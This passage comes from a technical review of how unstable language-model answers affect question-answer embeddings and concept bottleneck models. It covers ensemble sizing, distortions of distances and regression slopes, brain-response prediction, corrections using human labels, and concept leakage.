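If the variance between models is three times the variance between wordings, the ensemble should have three times as many models as wordings. The example below uses 12 calls per text, with invented variances of 0.06 for models, 0.02 for wordings, 0.02 for combinations of model and wording, and 0.03 for runs.

| Models | Wordings | Runs | Variance of the stored average |
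|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.024 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.029 |

A single call would have a variance of 0.13, so 12 runs of one prompt reduce it by only a fifth. The formula leaves out errors that all models share and treats the models as equally good. In practice, the number of good models limits $M$, and the remaining calls should go to different wordings.

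Most published results suggest that combining answers from several models helps more than combining answers from several wordings. In *SynthAVE*, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. In Messing's study of safety ratings, differences between the judging models accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score, and the prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also found that prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources. But the relative importance of model and wording depends on the task. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% under different wordings.

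A pilot can help the researcher decide how many wordings, runs and models to use. Three models, three wordings and two runs on 200 texts take 3,600 calls per concept question and are enough for a rough estimate of all four variances. If there are many questions, the researcher can run the pilot on a sample of them. Without a pilot, two or three models with two or three wordings each, run once at temperature 0, are a reasonable start.

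Messing projects that using three judges with three prompts each would halve the standard error of the safety score compared with a single call per item, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight runs with the same three judges would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single call. These figures are for an average over many items, in which the noise from repeated runs largely cancels. That noise is a larger share of the total error in a single feature value.

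Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five wordings, 20 runs and two models for a single label, or 120 to 200 calls per text. Labeling 1,000 texts for five concepts would therefore take at least 600,000 calls. *SynthAVE*'s 267,246 calls cost $290.50, about a tenth of a cent each, so 600,000 calls would cost roughly $650 at that price. The 20 runs measure the noise, and the formula gives no reason to keep doing them once the researcher knows how large the noise is.

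Collecting repeated answers is expensive for large embeddings. Replacing each of the 104 million answers used to build the full QA-Emb with six would cost about $680,000 at the same price per answer, and its existing ensemble of two models and two prompts brought only a small gain. A cheaper option is to collect six answers each for only 1,000 texts per question and train classifiers on the averages. This would take about four million calls and cost roughly $4,400. The classifiers would add errors, but they would learn from steadier labels.

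Another way to reduce the number of calls is to ask more only where the answers split. If two wordings disagree on 10% of the texts, asking eight more times about those texts brings the average to 2.8 calls per text instead of 10. *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (2025) presents a similar, automated method that starts with large panels of models and switches to the cheapest combination that still meets an accuracy target. The target is relative to the accuracy of the full panel, which did worse than the best single model on film reviews because the models' errors overlapped. Neither method detects texts on which all the wordings or models give the same wrong answer.

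## What unstable answers do to embeddings

Even a good ensemble leaves some answers unstable. How much this matters depends on what the embedding is used for. A search engine compares whole vectors, a regression gives each feature a weight, and a scientist may want to interpret one of those weights.

### Distances between texts

The simplest distance between two yes/no embeddings is the number of questions on which they differ. Suppose a researcher embeds a text with 1,000 questions, rewords all of them and embeds it again. At a flip rate of 4%, the two embeddings of the same text differ on 40 questions.

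Whether 40 is a lot depends on how far apart different texts are. If every question has the base rate $\pi$ and the answers for two unrelated texts are independent, the texts differ on a given question with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. At a base rate of 5%, they differ in

$$1000\times2\times0.05\times0.95=95$$

places, so the reworded text is almost half as far from itself as from a text on another subject.

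| Base rate | Unrelated texts differ in | The same text differs from itself in | Share of its 1s that survive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 places | 40 places | 96% |
| 12% | 211 places | 40 places | 83% |
| 5% | 95 places | 40 places | 60% |

The last column assumes that rewording doesn't change the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, a text has about 50 1s. Rewording turns 20 of them into 0s and the same number of 0s into 1s.

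A search for the text itself would still nearly always succeed, because distances of 40 and 95 seldom overlap if the questions are independent. Real questions are related, which makes distances vary more. The order of similar results is less stable. Suppose the query and two documents have 50 1s each, and the query shares 31 of them with document A and 29 with document B, which puts A at a distance of 38 and B at 42. If the researcher embeds only the query under the new wording, B ends up closer to the query than A about a quarter of the time, assuming that 20 of the shared 1s are common to all three texts and that flips are independent.

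Benara and colleagues ran a search experiment with a mismatch of this kind. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 questions about search queries, such as "Is this query related to a specific timeframe?", and a simple rule reworded them for documents. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. QA-Emb scored 0.45, far below the 0.77 of BM25, a standard method based on matching words. Adding QA-Emb to BM25 raised the score to 0.80. The experiment does not show how much the rewording lowered QA-Emb's score, because a short query and a long document would often get different answers under any wording.

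Flips harm clustering most when they all go the same way. Suppose a researcher embeds half a collection with one prompt and half with another, and 40 of the 1,000 questions get a "no" for every text under the first prompt but a "yes" under the second. The flip rate is again 4%. Every pair of texts from different halves is 40 places further apart, while distances within each half stay the same. Two texts on the same topic that would have differed in 60 places now differ in 100. That is more than two unrelated texts from the same half, so a clustering program may sort the collection by prompt. Using one prompt throughout prevents this, although the clusters will reflect that prompt's standards.

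Removing questions can also help. If 100 of the 1,000 questions cause half the flips, dropping them cuts the distance between two embeddings of the same text from 40 to 20, but the distance between unrelated texts only from 95 to about 86. Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 drop questions because they were irrelevant to the collection, not because their answers were unstable. This left about 26 of 100 questions on average and doubled the difference between cross-category and within-category distances, from 0.095 to 0.191.

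### The slope of a single feature

In a regression, random errors in a feature make its effect look smaller. Let $x$ be the correct value of a yes/no feature with base rate $\pi$, and let the outcome be $y=a+bx+e$, with $e$ unrelated to $x$. The stored value $x'$ is wrong with probability $f$, whatever the text. The stored feature then has the base rate $\pi'=\pi+f(1-2\pi)$, and the fitted slope $b'$ is the covariance of $x'$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x'$:

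$$\frac{b'}{b}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,x')}{\operatorname{Var}(x')}=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)(1-2f)}{\pi'(1-\pi')}.$$

With $f=0.04$ and a base rate of 50%, $\pi'$ is also 50% and the ratio is $1-2f=0.92$. With a base rate of 5%, $\pi'$ is 8.6% and the ratio is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.95\times0.92}{0.086\times0.914}=0.56.$$

Rare concepts lose so much because many of the texts marked 1 don't have the concept. Of 1,000 texts, 50 have the concept, and 48 of those are still marked 1. Of the other 950, 38 are wrongly marked 1. Only 48 of the 86 texts marked 1 therefore have the concept, so the difference in average outcome between them and the rest is little more than half what it should be.

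Here 4% is the share of answers that are wrong, whereas researchers usually measure how often two wordings disagree. If two wordings make independent errors at the same rate and disagree on 4% of the texts, each is wrong on about 2%. At a base rate of 5%, the slope is then 72% of its true value. Cohen's kappa between the two wordings would be 0.69, so kappa roughly estimates the fraction of the slope that remains.

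For graded ratings with random noise, *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives the standard result that the fitted slope is the true slope times the share of the rating's variance that is not noise. Yes/no features don't quite fit this rule, because a wrong 1 is always too high and a wrong 0 is always too low. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cautions that the standard result need not apply to misclassified categories.

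For a rare concept, false 1s shrink the slope more than missed 1s do. In the earlier yes-bias example, the model stored a 1 for all 120 sentences that mention time and for 44 others, which reduces the slope to 73% of its true value. A model with a no-bias that misses 44 of the 120 and adds no false 1s is equally accurate, but the slope falls only to 95%.

### Effects that do not exist

Random errors can also make a feature appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose two features each have a base rate of 5% and correlate at 0.7, and only the first affects the outcome, with a slope of 1. If 4% of the first feature's values flip at random and the second has no errors, a regression on both gives them slopes of 0.38 and 0.46. The second feature gets the larger slope because it carries information about the first that the noise has hidden. Question lists contain many correlated features,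 and *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* notes that noise in one predictor generally biases the coefficients of all the predictors it correlates with.

Errors that depend on something related to the outcome can produce a false effect even with only one feature. Suppose half of all articles are long, long articles score ten points higher on some outcome, and the concept has no effect and is equally common in both halves. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for 10% of the long articles without the concept, articles marked 1 score 2.7 points higher on average than the others. More data makes this false effect look more certain. Adding article length to the regression would remove it, but a researcher would have to suspect length first.

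The risk grows when one model labels both the feature and the outcome. If the model answers "yes" to everything on one text in 20, two unrelated concepts with base rates of 5% will appear to correlate at 0.49. Camuffo and colleagues note that small random errors mainly shrink coefficients, while large, systematically correlated errors make estimates wrong at any sample size. Such errors are one source of the false findings that Baumann and colleagues counted.

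### Good predictions from imperfect answers

QA-Emb's brain experiments show how well embeddings can predict brain responses even when some answers are wrong. With all 674 questions, the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.116 across three people. This was 26% higher than with Eng1000, an older readable set of 985 word-based features, and 5% higher than with the language model BERT, but 7% lower than with the best features from the inner layers of LLaMA models. For one of the three people, the 29-question version reached 0.122, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000.

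Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, started from 606 questions and kept the 35 that were most consistently useful. These gave an average correlation of 0.097, 13.9% better than Eng1000. Across eight people, the 35 questions also beat LLaMA features by 12.0% with all the training data and by 43.4% with only five stories.

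Later comparisons favour other features. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) analysed existing scans of the language regions of eight people who had listened to 200 sentences. They broke a small language model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of them active at once, and added a measure of how unexpected the words were. This combination predicted the responses better than QA-Emb's 29 questions, although Benara and colleagues had chosen those questions for podcast stories. In *SCRIBE*, 65 graded properties predicted responses across the whole brain about as well as the 35 questions, and better in the angular gyrus, a region involved in combining meanings, but Llama 2's context-sensitive features predicted better than the 65 properties.

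Prediction can work despite wrong answers because it pools many answers. There are 154,000 story fragments for about 27,000 brain scans, so each scan draws on between five and six fragments on average and, with 674 questions per fragment, about 3,800 answers. Pooling partly cancels errors that vary from fragment to fragment. Errors that persist across fragments, such as those caused by a wording that sets too strict a standard, remain, but other questions can make up for them.

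Suppose ten questions reflect one property that drives a brain response, and each question's answers measure it with a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the ten has a reliability of 0.91. Predictions from this average reach $\sqrt{0.91}$, or 95.3%, of the correlation that perfect answers would give. If a researcher replaces the answers to one question with coin tosses and fits the weights again, predictions from the other nine still reach 94.9%. The weight of the randomized question drops to about zero, and a reader of the weights would conclude that the brain region does not respond to that concept.

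### What the weights mean

Singh and colleagues interpret the weights as maps of which brain areas respond to which concepts, and they test those maps in three ways.

| Comparison with the question weights | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Maps from a survey of published brain studies (27 questions) | 0.17 |
| Responses to new stories written for each question, one person | 0.16 |
| The same, in the best-predicted 1% of brain locations | 0.43 |
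| Weights from other people | 0.30 |

The new stories provide the most direct test. A language model wrote paragraphs that each emphasised one of the concepts, and the researchers measured the average brain response to each type of paragraph without using the yes/no answers. The correlation was positive for 33 of the 35 questions, so the weights contain information about the concepts. Still, a correlation of 0.43 leaves more than 80% of the variation in the maps unexplained, and even in the best-predicted locations only eight questions had individually significant results. Noise in the scans, imperfect stories and wrong answers could all contribute. As with QA-Emb's maps, agreement between people cannot rule out wrong answers.

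Other objections would remain even if every answer were right. Nastase (2026), in *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues*, points out that rotating the features would leave the predictions unchanged but change every weight. If $v$ is the vector of answers and $\theta$ the vector of weights, a rotation $R$ gives new features $Rv$ and new weights $R\theta$, and

$$(R\theta)^{T}(Rv)=\theta^{T}R^{T}R\,v=\theta^{T}v.$$

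Suppose a brain region has a weight of 3 for "mentions a place" and 1 for "mentions a time". If we replace these features with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, the weights become 2.83 and 1.41, and every prediction stays the same. But we would now describe the region as responding mainly to places and times together, rather than mainly to places. Ridge regression gives no basis for preferring either description, because a rotation also leaves its penalty on large weights unchanged. A procedure that selects a few features does depend on the starting set, but that set consists of questions that people and GPT-4 happened to write.

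Nastase accepts that the questions are convenient for the experimenter but doubts that they are special for the brain. A "journey" map may show where brain responses track the presence of a journey without explaining what those areas compute. A language model's internal features present the same problem. According to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), a single layer may hold thousands of features, any combination of which may support the prediction.

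The review is broadly favourable, but it questions the claim that 35 questions predict better than LLaMA:

- LLaMA clearly did better for one of the three original participants, and for another the advantage of the questions vanished when the analysis covered all brain locations instead of 100 summary components.
- LLaMA received only ten words of context.
- The researchers had selected the 35 questions on the full training data, which helps them in the comparison with five stories. The 43% gain there is a rise in correlation of only about 0.01, by Nastase's reading of the chart.
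- On recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, the questions alone were among the weakest features, and they did well only with added information about the sound.

Nastase asks for a test with 35 LLaMA features selected in the same way, to show whether the small number of features explains the advantage. The evidence so far supports the more modest claim, which Nastase would accept, that the questions predict about as well as the language model's features and are easier to interpret.

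Singh and colleagues' case for readable features does not depend on doing better in that comparison. They ask whether a model that is as hard to understand as the brain itself advances science. A question such as "Does the input mention time?" makes a verbal theory testable, because its predictions can turn out to be wrong. On the project's web page, Microsoft researchers stress that a reader can see the whole model at once, as 35 questions and their maps, without needing a later summary of what it has learned. The question about specific locations has large weights in areas already known to respond to places. Other results were less expected. For example, 12 researchers who rated the importance of the questions put the one about technical terminology well below its actual rank in prediction.

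This is a good answer to Nastase on one point, since a rotated feature such as "place plus time, divided by $\sqrt2$" is harder to state as a theory and to write a test story for. But the argument depends on correct answers as well as readable labels, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate answers compromise the interpretation. If the model answers "yes" to the terminology question whenever a sentence contains a rare word, the map shows a response to rare words but labels it as a response to terminology.

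### Correcting the estimates with human labels

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, distinguish prediction from estimation. A researcher who only wants to forecast an outcome from text can judge the features by how well they forecast it, if the language model did not see the outcomes in training. A researcher who wants to estimate how a concept relates to an outcome needs more than the model's answers. The advice in the paper's 2024 version was "don't" for anyone who cannot collect validation data and model the errors.

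The simplest correction applies to a base rate. Suppose a model with a yes-bias marks 16.4% of 10,000 texts as mentioning time. People label 500 of the texts, chosen at random, and in that sample the model's rate is 4.4 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting this difference from 16.4% gives an estimate of 12%. Its standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.5 for the 500 human labels alone, so the model's answers add precision even though they are biased. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference.

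Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies a similar correction to each text. Let $\hat g_i$ be a prediction of the human label for text $i$, based on the model's answer and other information. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ is the probability with which the researcher chose it for labelling, and $Y_i$ is the human label. The analysis then uses

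$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{s_i}\,(Y_i-\hat g_i).$$

With 500 of 10,000 texts labelled, $s_i$ is 0.05. An unlabelled text with a prediction of 0.9 keeps that value. If a person labels it 1, its value becomes $0.9+20\times0.1=2.9$, and if they label it 0, it becomes −17.1. These values aren't meaningful for single texts, but their average is right because the correction from each labelled text represents the errors of 20 texts. In a simulated regression by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The corrected intervals had the right coverage.

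That method corrects labels used as the outcome, whereas question-answer features are usually predictors. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to predictors that a model has filled in. In the simplest version, the researcher fits the same regression three times. Suppose the slope is 0.56 with model answers on all texts, 0.60 with model answers on the labelled sample and 1.05 with human answers on that sample. Switching from model to human answers raises the slope by 0.45 in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all texts is 0.56 + 0.45 = 1.01.

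These corrections work whatever errors the model makes, but they rest on assumptions about the human labels:

- The researcher must know each text's chance of selection, and no text may have a chance of zero. Labelling only easy texts, or texts from another collection, breaks this rule.
- The sample must be large enough. At a base rate of 5%, 500 texts contain only about 25 positives, and the corrected slope will be imprecise.
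- The human label must be right, or at least define what the researcher means by the concept.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax the last assumption. Ordinary annotators label the sample, and an expert rules on part of it, including some texts on which the annotators agree. The method still treats the expert's rulings as the truth. It uses them to adjust the annotators' labels, then uses the adjusted labels to correct the model's. In the paper's experiments, when the annotators' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's rulings.

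Methods that need fewer human labels assume more about the errors. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) adjusts the coefficients using known error rates and base rates, much as dividing the slope of 0.56 by the ratio derived above would restore it to 1. The adjustment fails if the errors depend on the outcome. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) avoids human labels by having a model measure the same thing several times from separate samples of the input, so that one measurement can correct for noise in another. This requires the measurements to have independent errors. Different wordings and models often share errors, so using their answers as the repeated measurements would correct too little.

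Human labels are practical for a small set of features. To correct all 35 weights in Singh and colleagues' model together, a researcher would need human answers to all 35 questions on the same fragments, or 17,500 answers for 500 fragments. Because neighbouring fragments overlap, the researcher should sample whole passages, and Kluger and colleagues' method allows for such clustered samples. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experts label 5% to 10% of a collection. For the 154,000 story fragments, that would be at least 7,700 fragments, or about 270,000 answers.

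Researchers can use human labels on a sample of texts to correct averages and regression slopes, but this doesn't correct the stored answers for the remaining texts. The labels therefore don't improve a search engine's comparison of two unlabelled texts, unless the researcher also uses them to find and remove the worst questions.

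## What unstable answers do to concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model with only three or five concepts, the other answers can rarely make up for a wrong one. Its users also expect to read each value and correct it where necessary.

### One wrong answer, from training to correction

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of going home. A language model reads each doctor's note and answers whether the patient is elderly ($E$), lives alone ($L$) and has missed appointments ($M$). The predictor is

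$$p=\sigma(-2+1.5E+L+M).$$

In this invented example, the risk jumps at age 80, and the model answers "yes" to the first question for patients aged 80 or over. The weights are therefore correct for the answers the model usually gives.

An 84-year-old who lives alone and has kept every appointment should get the values 1, 1 and 0, which give a risk of 62%. If the wording of the first question makes the model answer "no", the predicted risk drops to 27%. The explanation is also wrong, because it gives living alone as the only reason for concern. A nurse who spots the mistake can change the first value back to 1, which restores the prediction of 62%.

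The nurse can't fully repair the prediction if the researcher fitted the weights to answers with similar mistakes. Suppose 10% of the training answers about age flipped at random, 15% of the patients are 80 or over, half live alone and a fifth have missed appointments. The weight on "elderly" then shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.9, much as regression slopes shrink when an input is measured with error. With these weights, entering the correct value raises the predicted risk from 28% to only 49%.

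### Random errors in bird labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured such damage on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes/no traits, such as a grey back. One network learned to recognise the traits, and a separate linear predictor learned to name the species from those traits. Before training, the researchers flipped each trait label independently with a fixed probability.

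| Labels flipped | Traits recognised correctly | Species named correctly | Species named correctly after correcting every trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The trait accuracies make the labels look better than they are. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of the trait labels in this collection are positive, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 80%. If 10% of all the labels are flipped, 69% of the resulting positive labels are correct. That share falls to 50% when 20% are flipped and to 27% when 40% are flipped.

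The last column of the table separates the two kinds of damage in the hospital example. At 20% noise, the linear predictor still identifies 95.7% of the species when given the correct traits, so most of the loss comes from wrong trait values. At 40% noise, the predictor has also learned poor weights, and it is less accurate with all 112 traits corrected than the clean model is with none corrected. Flipping species labels did little harm by comparison.

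A second dataset, with 50 kinds of animal and 85 traits, was less sensitive to noise. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.1% at 30% noise and to 41.9% at 40%.

Park and colleagues also measured interpretability with an alignment score, which reflects how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts. For the birds, this score fell from 84.3% to 58.4% at 40% noise. In the explanation for one sparrow, the weights on informative traits such as a grey back shrank almost to zero, while irrelevant traits gained influence. At 20% noise, the most important traits had mostly kept their order.

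The damage was concentrated in a minority of traits. The researchers call a trait susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of traits met this definition. At 20% noise, accuracy was 66% on the susceptible traits and 99% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five traits that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

Park and colleagues suggest that the susceptible traits have more ambiguous meanings. But the random flips affect clear and ambiguous traits equally often, so it seems at least as likely that the susceptible traits are mostly those a species actually has, which become hard to learn when so many of the positive labels are false. The share of susceptible traits is close to the 20% of labels that are positive.

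The researchers tested two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, is a training method that looks for network settings at which small changes do not raise the error much. It raised accuracy on the birds from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 74.3% to 79.0% without noise, so it seems to improve accuracy in general more than it helps with wrong labels specifically.

The second remedy is to correct the traits on which the network is least certain. At 20% noise, correcting ten random traits per photo raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten least certain raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% with the first remedy added. At 40% noise, accuracy with both remedies reached only 12.4%. Correcting uncertain traits first is a good use of a reviewer's time when the network is unsure about the traits it gets wrong, but it will miss any confident errors.

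### Labels from a language model

Language models don't make independent errors like these. In a smaller test, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT supply the trait labels once per species, whereas the model De Santis and colleagues tested labelled individual photographs. A bottleneck model trained on ChatGPT's labels named 68.5% of the species correctly, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the original labels.

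The researchers report that ChatGPT's labels agreed with the original ones only 21.8% of the time. This figure can hardly be raw agreement over all the yes/no labels, since always answering "no" would give about 80%. It may be the overlap among traits marked as present. The labels were poor by any such measure, yet the model lost 5.8 percentage points with them, about a third of the 16.6 points it lost when only 10% of the labels were flipped at random.

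The difference is probably due to consistency. If ChatGPT wrongly labels a species as having a brown breast, every photo of that species gets the same wrong label. The network can learn to output "brown breast" for whatever that species looks like, and the predictor can use that output to identify the species. A stable error can therefore do little harm to predictions, but it changes what the concept means inside the model.

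### When the right answer makes the prediction worse

This creates a problem for anyone who corrects a value. In the hospital example, the language model counts patients as elderly from the age of 80, but the nurse may use the word for anyone over 65. A 72-year-old who lives alone and has kept every appointment gets the values 0, 1 and 0 and a risk of 27%, which is correct. The nurse sees "elderly: no" and enters a 1, which raises the prediction to 62%. The nurse's answer is right by ordinary usage, but the weight of 1.5 is meant for patients the language model would count as elderly.

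The nurse makes the same edit for the 84-year-old and the 72-year-old. It helps the 84-year-old because the model's answer departed from its usual standard (self-inconsistency), but it harms the 72-year-old because the nurse's standard differs from the model's (human divergence).

For a group of patients whose value is in dispute, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the predictions with a 0 and a 1, and let $r$ be the share who actually return. Entering a 1 for all of them lowers the average squared error only if

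$$r>\tfrac12(p_0+p_1).$$

In the example, the limit is 45%. If 80 of 100 disputed patients are between 65 and 79 and the other 20 are older, 34% will return, and correcting all 100 makes the predictions worse overall. A hospital can run this check on past patients before it lets staff change values.

Published tests of corrections rarely settle how a person's answers would do, because most of them use values that suit the predictor:

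- *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which predicts from a written caption of an image, inserted the top-ranked concept of the correct class into the caption. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes that the model most often got wrong, but choosing the concept required knowing the correct class.
- Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, train small predictors on a language model's yes/no answers about texts. They replace a predictor's output with the language model's own answer to find out which predictor to retrain. In their example, one predictor misses a complaint about waiting in a restaurant review, and the final verdict is still "negative" but less confident.

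*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the score of every concept labelled as present in an image by a fixed amount. A mild increase gave the best balance between fixing wrong predictions and preserving correct ones, so larger increases evidently spoiled some correct predictions even though they moved scores further towards the correct labels. Editing a single score could still work well. The model had predicted a barbershop for one image because of a sign that was not there, and setting the score for that sign to zero corrected the prediction.

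Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Park and colleagues deliberately entered wrong values, the model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few of them, while models trained on noisy labels lost much more.

The simplest way to reduce the mismatch is to define the concept in the question, for example as "aged 80 or over", and show the reviewer the same definition. A researcher can also ask the model the question in several wordings before accepting a correction. If the answers differ, the stored value may be a slip, but if they are all "no", the reviewer is probably applying a different standard.

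*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the input. Editing the input can keep the value consistent with how the model interprets the concept. If a nurse adds a missing age to the note and the model answers again, the value should change to 1 for an 84-year-old and stay at 0 for a 72-year-old.

The researcher can also refit the predictor on human answers. If a quarter of the patients are between 65 and 79, both patients in the example would get a risk of about 40%. That is less accurate for both than 27% and 62%, because the nurse's category mixes two levels of risk. But the label means what the nurse thinks it means, and a correction has the effect the nurse expects.

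### Leakage

Graded answers create a different problem, called leakage. Feng and colleagues warned that these answers can carry information that helps predict the outcome but does not belong to the named concept. Suppose the language model gives "elderly" a score of 0.4 for a frail 72-year-old and 0.1 for a fit one. Frail patients return more often, so the predictions improve. But in the explanation, one patient is more elderly than the other, although they are the same age. If the nurse replaces the 0.4 with a 0 or a 1, the information about frailty is lost.

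*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) measures leakage about the outcome, as in this example, separately from leakage between concepts, as when the score for "elderly" also rises for patients who live alone.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared bottleneck models trained on human concept labels with others trained on labels from models that process both images and text. Their test for leakage starts with the concepts whose true values say least about the outcome. It trains one classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the bottleneck's values, and repeats this for every $\ell$ up to the full number $k$. With $F_\ell^{\text{true}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{model}}$ for the two classifiers' scores (the F1 score, which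 is 1 for perfect predictions),

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_\ell^{\text{model}}-F_\ell^{\text{true}},\,0\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\big(1-F_\ell^{\text{true}}\big)}.$$

The result is 0 if the bottleneck's values never predict the outcome better than the true ones do, and 1 if they always predict it perfectly.

On photographs of celebrities, the task was to predict a person's gender from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. A bottleneck trained on yes/no answers from LLaVA, an open model, scored 0.95, exactly the same as one trained on human labels. Yet LLaVA's answers had an average precision of only 0.69 and recall of 0.67 against those labels, and leakage was 0.99, compared with 0.41 for the human labels. A researcher who looked only at the predictions would have found no difference between the two. (The labels from LLaVA were yes or no, but the networks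 trained on them passed graded scores to the final predictor.)

Drawings of simple shapes gave a similar result. One bottleneck used graded similarity scores from CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. CLIP's labels had a precision and recall of barely 0.3, but the bottleneck detected a red pill-shaped object with a score of 0.96. On the bird photographs, however, the models without human trait labels showed almost no leakage.

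Park and colleagues found another case in which a model was accurate despite poor concepts. When they jointly trained the two halves of the animal-recognition model, it still identified 81.7% of the animals at 40% noise, although only 57.4% of its trait values were correct. Joint training rewards the first half for any value that helps the second, even if that value doesn't match the named trait.

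Storing only yes or no limits how much information can leak, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models built this way. But if a language model answers "yes" to "elderly" for frail 72-year-olds and "no" for fit ones, it still leaks the same information in a single digit. A researcher can detect this by comparing a predictor fitted to the model's answers with one fitted to human answers on the same labelled texts. If the model's answers predict better, they either contain extra information or follow a more useful version of the concept, as the cut-off at 80 did. Reading the disputed texts should show which.

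Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose an information-theoretic measure of leakage. They tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. Someone who only wants good predictions may not mind leakage, but then the concept names should not serve as an explanation of those predictions.

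### Methods that represent uncertainty

A bottleneck model normally treats each stored answer as certain. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) instead uses conformal prediction to decide which labels to trust. Conformal methods use a separate calibration set to choose a threshold with a guarantee for new cases.

GPT-3 first lists features for recognising each class of image. An object detector then looks for these features in each training image and reports its confidence in each match. The method keeps a feature if the confidence is at least $1-\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps more features. Three losses measure whether the features kept for an image resemble it more than other classes' features do, whether they cover the range of features listed for its class, and whether they differ from one another. For each loss, the method averages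 over the $N$ calibration images and finds

$$\hat\lambda=\min\Big\{\lambda:\ \hat R(\lambda)\le\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{N}\Big\},$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss and $\alpha$ is the highest value that the researcher will accept. It then uses the largest of the three thresholds. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the expected value of each loss stays below its limit.

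The guarantee covers the average quality of sets of features, as measured by computed similarities, but not whether a given answer is true. Adding a feature to a set can never increase any of the three losses, even if the feature is absent from the image, so only the detector's confidence and the preference for small sets keep false features out. In the published example, they removed "yellow eyes" from a bird that did not have them. On the bird photographs, the method named 75.5% of the species correctly, compared with 74.4% for a similar method without the guarantee.

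The training labels can also leak information about an image's correct class through their pattern of 0s. The detector looks only for the features listed for that class, so every feature that belongs solely to other classes gets a 0 without being checked.

The guarantee does not account for how the features are worded. If a researcher rephrased them, the detector's confidence would change. A new threshold could restore the average guarantee, but individual labels could still flip.

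Feng and colleagues represent a different uncertainty in their method, BC-LLM: which concepts belong in the model at all. It starts with a small set of concept questions and repeatedly tries to replace one of them. A language model sees key phrases associated with the outcome in half of the data and proposes about ten new questions. It answers them for every text, and the method picks one candidate according to how well the resulting set predicts the other half. In the simplest version, with one candidate, the new set $c'$ replaces the old set $c$ with probability

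$$\min\left\{\frac{p(y_{\text{rest}}\mid y_{\text{seen}},c')}{p(y_{\text{rest}}\mid y_{\text{seen}},c)},\,1\right\},$$

where $y_{\text{seen}}$ and $y_{\text{rest}}$ are the outcomes in the two halves. A better set always wins, and a slightly worse one sometimes does. The final prediction averages over the sets visited late in the search, and a question's share of those sets indicates how strongly the data support it.

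In one application, BC-LLM searched clinical notes for concepts that would improve a hospital's model for predicting readmission after heart failure. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the concept sets and uncontrolled diabetes in 41%. Using the notes raised the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a patient who returns above one who does not) from 0.60 to 0.64.

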